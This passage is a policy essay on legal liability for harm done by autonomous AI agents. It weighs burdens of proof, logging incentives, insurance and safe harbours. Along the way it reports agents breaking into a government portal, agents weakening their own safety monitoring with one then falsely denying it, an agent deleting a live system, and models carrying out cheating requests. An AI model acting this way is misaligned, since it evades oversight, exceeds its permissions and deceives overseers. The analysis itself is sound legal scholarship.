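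Much of the anger was about the delay, which no agent had caused. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes the government's complaint. OpenAI replied that it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*, 2026). It also conceded to the committee that it had handled the matter badly (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026). Wanting to be accurate is a fair reason to delay a full explanation but a poor reason to delay a warning, because Services Australia could have closed the gap and checked its own logs for traces without knowing why the agent had come.

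Like Hugging Face, Australia depended on OpenAI for evidence that nobody had ordered the break-in. Anthropic's evidence at the same hearing had a similar limit. The company told the committee that it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems.

OpenAI has also published shorter accounts of other incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) counts 19 cases by the middle of that month, most of them from May or June. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. In both cases people had given instructions and the agents read too much into them, so "nobody told it to" would be a misleading summary. The published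 cases include only what OpenAI noticed and decided to release, so they can't show how often its agents act without instructions.

### Why air accident inquiries don't assign blame

Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to decide blame or liability. A pilot who fears a lawsuit may not admit to misreading an instrument, and the airline then can't learn that the instrument is easy to misread. Investigators looking for a culprit may also stop once they have found one, even if the cockpit's design or the airline's training would lead the next pilot to make the same mistake.

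Countries differ in how far they keep accident investigation reports out of court. In the United States, federal law bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The Board's regulations apply this bar to its analysis and finding of probable cause, but not to the investigators' factual reports. Someone suing over a crash can therefore use the facts but needs another expert to explain the cause.

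English courts are more willing to admit the whole report. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), about a passenger who died in a vintage biplane, the Court of Appeal allowed the claimants to rely on the official accident report, including its expert opinions. The courts are more protective of what witnesses tell investigators. After a jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015 and killed eleven people, the police asked for the investigators' material. The High Court released film from the cockpit but not the pilot's statements, because future witnesses might be less frank if the police could obtain what they said.

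American pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If a pilot reports a violation within ten days, the aviation regulator may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it generally waives the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. A platform could similarly reduce the penalty for an operator who promptly reports what their agent did and hands over the log.

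Investigators of agent incidents would learn much less if companies expected every admission to be used against them in a lawsuit. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that liability for the recent intrusions is unsettled, so OpenAI took some risk by disclosing that a team had seen warning signs in May. A lawyer suing for negligence would probably start with that fact. Another company's lawyers might advise it to leave out such a disclosure, and other developers would then not learn that the warning had failed to reach the right people. In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already offers some protection by preventing plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, but courts have often admitted the internal analysis that led to those improvements.

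A company's report about itself doesn't deserve the same protection from use in court as an air accident report. Airlines and manufacturers contribute experts to an American crash investigation, but the Board controls the inquiry and writes the conclusions. No equivalent body investigates AI agents. If courts excluded OpenAI's own account, victims would lose one of their few sources of information, with no independent findings to replace it.

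A better arrangement would protect what people tell an independent investigator, and the investigator's opinion about the cause, but leave the underlying records available to courts. If the caterer told the investigator that she had never read her agent's configuration file, the baker couldn't quote her, but he could still obtain the file, the prompts and the log. The caterer should lose the protection if she hid or deleted any of those records.

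### When a company blames its staff instead

Companies sometimes make the opposite claim and blame a person instead of the agent. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, the previous December. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to examine their costs, in one region. Employees told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to delete and recreate the system it was working on. Amazon publicly replied that the cause was user error, not AI error. It said that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any software tool or a manual change.

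Amazon had an interest in this explanation because it sells Kiro to other companies. An operator using someone else's agent has the opposite interest, as Crane did when he blamed Cursor and Railway for the loss of PocketOS's database. A self-serving explanation can still be true, but an investigator should ask for the same records in both cases.

Amazon's explanation and its employees' account could both be true. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, permissions that are too broad are a contextual factor, and a bad decision to delete a system is a cognitive error. A person with the same permissions could have made the same change, but might not have. An investigator could test this by giving several engineers and Kiro the same task and permissions in copies of the system. If the engineers repaired the fault and Kiro repeatedly deleted everything, "user error" would be an incomplete explanation.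 Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, which can catch mistakes by either an engineer or an agent.

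## Choose the rule by what it makes operators do

Operators decide whether to keep a log before anything goes wrong, and their choice depends partly on who would have to prove what afterwards. Suppose a company runs an agent that has a 2 per cent chance each year of doing $500,000 of harm to an outsider, an expected loss of $10,000 a year. Full logging would cost the company $2,000 a year. The log would clear the company in half of all incidents, by showing that nobody told the agent to do the harmful act, and would show in the other half that somebody did.

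If the victim must prove that the company gave the instruction and can't do so without the log, a company with no log never pays. A company with a log spends $2,000 a year on it and loses half its cases, which costs another $5,000 a year on average. Keeping no records therefore saves $7,000 a year. Even a free log would cost the company $5,000 a year in lost cases, so cheaper storage wouldn't solve the problem.

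If the company must prove that it didn't give the instruction, it will lose every case when it has no log, at an average cost of $10,000 a year. With a log it pays $7,000, so logging saves $3,000 a year.

If the act counts as the company's whatever is in the log, the company owes an average of $10,000 a year, and logging adds $2,000. The log is then worth keeping only if it saves more than $2,000 a year by preventing harm or shifting some of the loss to someone else. For example, it could help staff cut the yearly risk from 2 per cent to less than 1.6 per cent, or help the company recover more than a fifth of its losses from the developer.

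The same reasoning works for any figures. In the table, p is the yearly chance of harm, H is the size of the harm, c is the yearly cost of logging, and q is the share of incidents in which the log would clear the operator.

| Rule | Yearly cost without a log | Yearly cost with a log | When logging pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim must prove the instruction | 0 | c + (1 − q)pH = $7,000 | Never |
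| The operator must disprove it | pH = $10,000 | c + (1 − q)pH = $7,000 | When c is less than qpH, here $5,000 |
| The act counts as the operator's either way | pH = $10,000 | c + pH = $12,000 | When the log saves more than c by preventing harm or shifting the loss |

When the operator must prove that it didn't give the instruction, keeping a log is worthwhile if the log would clear the operator in more than 20 per cent of incidents (c divided by pH). A company that never gives harmful orders will expect better odds than that and keep a log, but one that plans to give them won't. Courts would then have good reason to be suspicious of an operator without a log.

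The company gains most from preventing harm when the act counts as the operator's whether or not the operator instructed it, because each percentage point of risk the company removes saves it $5,000 a year. When the company must prove it didn't instruct the agent and keeps a log, the saving is only $2,500, because the company already wins half of its cases with the log. When the victim must prove the instruction and there is no log, prevention saves the company nothing.

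The first row is a little too bleak, because victims sometimes find other evidence, such as a prompt that passed through someone else's messaging app. An innocent operator may also keep a log because it fears a court will wrongly find against it. But an operator that expects courts to get the facts right has no reason to create evidence that can only hurt it.

### The temptation to forge a log

Making the operator prove there was no instruction also gives it a reason to forge its log. The company in the example loses an average of $5,000 a year in cases where an accurate log shows an instruction, and a perfect forgery would save all of it. In practice, the temptation comes after an incident, when someone at the company finds the instruction in the log and could avoid the whole $500,000 payment by deleting a line.

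If the court detects a forgery with probability d and then adds a penalty F, forging pays when (1 − d)H is greater than dF. With an even chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $500,000 to deter the company, but with a 90 per cent chance, about $56,000 is enough.

Detecting omissions and fabrications in an agent's log depends on who keeps the second copy. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cites a test in which a hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. An operator who must prove that it didn't instruct the agent should therefore have to produce a record held by someone else, at least when a lot of money is at stake.

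### What economists say about the burden of proof

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treat the burden of production as a way to save on the cost of lawsuits. In their model, both sides can get the evidence and know what it contains. The side with the burden presents the evidence only if it helps, and the other side stays silent. The court should therefore put the burden on the victim if

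chance that the event happened × victim's cost of proving it < chance that it didn't × operator's cost of proving that.

Suppose only one operator in ten gave an instruction, that finding it would cost a victim $60,000 in experts and court applications, and that producing a log costs an operator $3,000. The expected cost is $6,000 if the victim has the burden of proof (a tenth of $60,000) and $2,700 if the operator has it (nine tenths of $3,000), so the operator should have it even though most operators are innocent. Hay and Spier use the same reasoning to explain some existing presumptions. A warehouse that returns damaged goods has to show that it wasn't careless, and American taxpayers have to prove their case against the tax authority, because the warehouse and the taxpayer know their own affairs best.

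In Hay and Spier's basic model, the burden of proof doesn't affect how careful people are, as long as the law requires a sensible level of care. A defendant always loses if careless and wins if careful, no matter who has to present the evidence. But this result assumes that the evidence exists, and Hay and Spier make no claim about what happens when their assumptions fail. An agent's operator can often decide whether that evidence exists, which is why the burden matters so much in the example above.

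They also find that a court's expectations can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects the operator to lose when nobody presents evidence, an operator with a helpful log will produce it, so the court can reasonably read silence as an admission. But the court can't infer anything from the operator's silence if everyone expects the victim to lose. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) studies courts in which the parties can distort the evidence and also finds that fixing the burden in advance can help everyone avoid a bad outcome. A clear rule about missing logs would therefore be useful even if judges could in theory draw the right inference themselves.

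Sanchirico (2008), however, finds in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* that a dispute over someone's conduct influences that conduct most when the burden of proof is on their opponent, and that the law usually puts it there. On this view, the victim should have to prove what the operator did. The finding is a good reason not to shift the burden to the operator just because evidence is expensive. It is less persuasive when the victim has no evidence because the operator kept no log.

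Courts must also decide how strong the evidence has to be. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that the usual standards have surprisingly little reasoning behind them. A doctor deciding whether to operate considers how much the operation would help a sick patient and harm a healthy one, not just whether the patient is more than 50 per cent likely to be ill. Kaplow would similarly weigh how much harm a standard deters against how much useful activity it discourages, since people give up harmless activities if courts may mistakenly punish them. A court could therefore require less proof to award compensation for an agent's insults than to impose a penalty that might make hospitals stop using agents to watch for equipment failures.

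Another approach is to charge people for the uncertainty they cause. In *Liability Under Uncertainty*, a draft chapter from a book with Alex Stein, Porat (1999) proposes holding people liable when their negligence leaves a case short of evidence. The amount would matter, because if the company in the example had to pay only what victims lost through the missing log, an average of $5,000 a year, it would still save $2,000 by not keeping one.

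### Vague instructions

An operator can also keep a perfect log and make sure it contains nothing incriminating. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine.

In the first study, 597 people each saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point they reported, so an honest report paid 35 cents and the biggest lie paid 60. About 95 per cent of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. The others had to delegate the reporting to a program. Honesty fell to about 75 per cent among people who had to write down what the program should report for each number, and to about 50 per cent among those who chose example data to train it. A last group only set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and about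 15 per cent of them chose full accuracy. In a second study, people could decline to delegate, and those who delegated behaved much like the delegators in the first study.

People usually instruct agents in words, however, and written instructions led to less cheating than the dial did. When 390 people wrote instructions for the same task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked human helpers for it about as often as they asked machines. But human helpers carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, even though they earned more by obeying, while AI models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and about 60 per cent in a second task, where cheating meant underreporting income and taking money from the Red Cross. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's message.

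The stakes were tiny and the models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to businesses in 2026. Delegation can also improve behavior, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found in a game about avoiding a shared loss. Still, the dial result is hard to dismiss, because the participants gained so little by cheating and so many did it once they no longer had to state it explicitly. Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions.

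A badly drafted burden of proof would have the same effect as the dial. Suppose the company only has to show that nobody explicitly ordered the harmful act. It replaces its detailed prompts with "get results", and can now use its log to clear itself in 90 per cent of incidents, up from 50. Suppose the looser wording also doubles the risk to 4 per cent a year. The expected harm rises from $10,000 to $20,000, but the company's own cost falls from $7,000 to $4,000. To avoid this, the operator should also have to show that it didn't set a goal it expected the agent to pursue by harmful means.

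### Deliberate ignorance

If liability depends on what operators know, some will avoid finding out. A commenter on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* imagined a model that hacks its operator's enemies whenever it expects the operator to escape liability. People who had heard rumours of this would choose that model and avoid learning more. Another commenter replied that such an operator would already be negligent. That is probably right, but the victim would have to prove that the operator had heard the rumours.

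Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations now use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. A company can't log an agent it doesn't know about, so it would lose under a rule that made it prove the agent wasn't told to do what it did. This seems fair for agents that used the company's accounts, because the company could discover them much more easily than a stranger could. Blycha and colleagues also argue that a director ought to know about unapproved use.

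### Too little supervision, and too much

A control test can discourage supervision if courts look at the control an operator actually used. Suppose having a person approve risky steps costs the company $3,000 a year and halves the risk to 1 per cent. If the company is liable whether or not it supervises the agent, approvals reduce its expected liability by $5,000 a year, which is more than they cost. But if it is liable only when it supervises, approvals cost it $8,000 a year ($3,000 for the staff and $5,000 in expected liability), while not supervising costs it nothing. Judging operators by their right to control the agent, as employers are judged by their right to control workers, removes this incentive not to supervise.

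Operators can also monitor too much, or do it only for show. *The Distortionary Effect of Evidence on Primary Behavior* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2010) argues that people will create evidence that helps them in court even when this harms others. Doctors order needless and sometimes harmful tests to prove that they were thorough, and landowners let a nuisance continue so that they can document it. An operator worried about the burden of proof might record every customer's messages for years, or ask staff to approve so many steps that they stop reading them. It might also fill the configuration file with prohibitions it doesn't expect the agent to follow.

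Parchomovsky and Stein accept that the extra evidence often makes courts more accurate, sometimes by enough to justify the cost. A rule could reduce the waste by saying which records are sufficient. Zhao suggests that a person could approve a defined batch of actions at once, such as sending three named documents to one recipient. The person would not have to approve each email separately, and there would still be a record that others can check.

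### Hobbyists and small operators

Full logging makes less sense for someone whose agent can't do much damage. With the same probabilities and a log that costs $2,000, logging pays only if the possible harm is more than $200,000. A hobbyist whose agent could do at most $20,000 of harm would rationally keep no log and accept losing any case.

The better solution is to make logging cheaper. If keeping the text of prompts and tool calls cost $50 a year, it would be worth the money whenever the possible harm exceeded $5,000. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers build logging and a way for users to see what the agent did into the agent itself, and that operators adapt the settings to their own use. A hobbyist would then only have to leave the log on.

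### Operators who can't pay or can't be found

No burden of proof has much effect on an operator with little to lose. If the company in the example has only $50,000 in assets, an incident can't cost it more than that. Having no log then costs it $1,000 a year, even if it must prove it didn't give the instruction, while keeping one costs $2,500. The figures are the same for a rich operator whom victims identify only one time in ten. Platforms and registers therefore have to solve the problem of anonymous operators before harm happens, because a court can't apply any burden of proof to someone nobody can identify.

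Strict liability also gives poor incentives to a company that an accident could bankrupt. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can spend $10 million to cut the risk to 1 per cent, $50 million to cut it to 0.5 per cent, or $200 million to cut it to 0.1 per cent. The $200 million option would be best for society. Under strict liability, however, the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so its best choice is the $10 million programme, which costs it $60 million including expected liability.

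Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule because a careful developer could escape liability altogether. On these figures, if courts treated the $50 million programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, because it would pay $50 million instead of $60 million. But if courts insisted on the $200 million programme, the developer would go back to the cheapest one and risk bankruptcy. For dangers of that size, regulators have to require precautions in advance, as Ramakrishnan also concludes.

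Insurance is a more practical answer for ordinary operators. At 20 per cent above the expected loss, an insurer would charge the company in the example $12,000 a year, or $6,000 if approvals halved the risk. It could also require the company to keep a log. But a company with $50,000 in assets wouldn't choose to pay $12,000 to avoid an expected loss of $1,000, so the operators who most need insurance are the least likely to buy it. SCL's *Liability for AI* reports that in 2019 an expert group advising on European law suggested making insurance compulsory where a technology puts outsiders at increased risk.

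Compulsory insurance works for cars because they have number plates and the police can stop them. A similar rule for agents would need a register, or platforms and payment companies that refused uninsured agents. Insurers also have to estimate the risk, which Ramakrishnan thinks is especially difficult for general-purpose models because people can use them in so many ways. A policy for an agent that orders spare parts up to a fixed limit should be much easier to price.

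### Passing the blame to the developer

When operators can recover part of their losses from developers, both benefit from good records. For an operator who is liable either way, the $2,000 log would be worth keeping once the operator could recover more than a fifth of its losses, and the developer would have a reason to add spending limits and confirmation steps. But the more the operator can recover, the less reason it has to be careful. If it could recover everything, it would gain nothing by reducing the risk. If the two split the loss equally, each would save $2,500 for every percentage point of risk removed, half as much as an operator who bears the whole loss.

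A fixed split is therefore a poor idea. Yao would base an operator's share on how much autonomy it knowingly granted and whether it ignored warning signs. Yao would give the developer the main share if the product let an agent publish accusations with no permission settings or review step. This gives each a reason to fix what it controls. Developers could still respond by writing long warnings, or by designing logs that record every choice the operator made but little about the model's mistakes. A court should give such a log less weight when deciding whether the product was defective.

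Liability may discourage developers from looking for problems as well as from disclosing them. A company that tests a model, finds a danger and releases the model anyway has created evidence of its negligence. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying because the public depends on these companies to discover the risks. According to Blycha and colleagues, California has already sued OpenAI, filing on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state says that OpenAI knowingly tested powerful models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety.

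### No-fault liability

The forum post, written after the Hugging Face intrusion, proposes treating an AI's acts as those of whoever deployed it. If the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. The operator would no longer gain from being vague or ignorant, and would save a dollar for every dollar of harm it prevented. One commenter adds that companies would no longer need to fear that testing for risks would create evidence of negligence, though the results could still count against them if a plaintiff sought punitive damages.

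The proposal covers crimes as well as compensation, which other commenters objected to. One compared the agent to a dog, whose owner may have to pay for a bite but isn't treated as if they had bitten the victim themselves. Another pointed out that individuals would set up a limited company to run the agent and avoid prison. The post's author replied that AI is more like an employee than a dog, and that companies found guilty usually pay a fine. That works for large companies, but it is little reason to expose individuals to prosecution for something they didn't intend. The proposal would be much stronger if it covered only compensation.

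Even then, strict liability could discourage useful work. Ramakrishnan objects that it makes people pay for all the harm they cause, although they receive only part of the benefit they create. A volunteer who runs an agent to fix bugs in free software might help thousands of people and earn nothing, and would probably stop if one bad change could cost $500,000. Supporters reply that governments should subsidise such work directly. Ramakrishnan doubts that any subsidy could be precise enough, and nobody is likely to set one up for volunteers. A better answer is to treat operators like employers. They would pay only if the agent did something that would have been wrongful for a competent person to do, however useful the work was.

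### A presumption that a log can rebut

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) proposed a middle course. Producers would have to build in logging where it was proportionate, given the cost, the risk and other people's rights. A missing log, or a failure to give the victim reasonable access to it, "should trigger a rebuttable presumption" (quoted by Out-Law) that whatever the victim needed the log to prove is true. A court could apply the same idea to operators who choose their own logging. In the example, the operator would then be $3,000 better off keeping a log, instead of $7,000 better off without one.

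The most serious difficulty is that an operator can leave a prompt out of the log. Zhao proves that no sound method can confirm a claim such as "a person approved every email" if the operator could have left out a violation without changing any record that someone else keeps. The same logic applies to a claim that nobody gave an instruction, so even an honest operator's flawless log would prove very little.

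The answer is again a second record, such as the model provider's copy of the prompts. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every important kind of action. If the two records match, a civil court can usually accept the operator's claim. The presumption fails when an operator runs a downloaded model at home and no second record exists. The court must then decide how far to trust the operator, as with any other witness.

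### Safe harbours for certified controls

A safe harbour gives operators and developers some protection from liability if they adopt approved precautions. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a version that gives companies immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, offered weaker protection. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it that June, an AI product certified by a private body designated by the attorney general would get a rebuttable presumption against liability. *Operational Agency* (2026) favours a defence that courts would develop themselves, based on weighing the risks and benefits of a system's design.

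A safe harbour lets operators know in advance what is enough to protect them from liability, so they have less reason to keep excessive records or avoid agents altogether. It could also make them more open, since admitting a weakness to an auditor would no longer expose them to a lawsuit.

Immunity from lawsuits gives people less reason to be careful, as the committee pointed out in its analysis of AB 316. Suppose certified controls cost the company $3,000 a year and halve the risk, preventing $5,000 of expected harm a year. Society benefits, but once the company has its certificate it gains nothing from reducing the risk further, and victims bear the remaining $5,000 a year. The certificate may also be out of date within weeks, because developers replace models and operators rewrite configuration files.

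Haykel suggests combining the approaches. One of his options, a no-fault compensation scheme, could fill part of this gap by paying victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Certified operators could finance it through their fees, and if each operator's fees rose with its accident record, operators would still have a reason to improve. A simpler solution is for the certificate to protect operators only from punitive damages and fines, which are meant to punish bad conduct. Operators would still have to compensate the people their agents harm.
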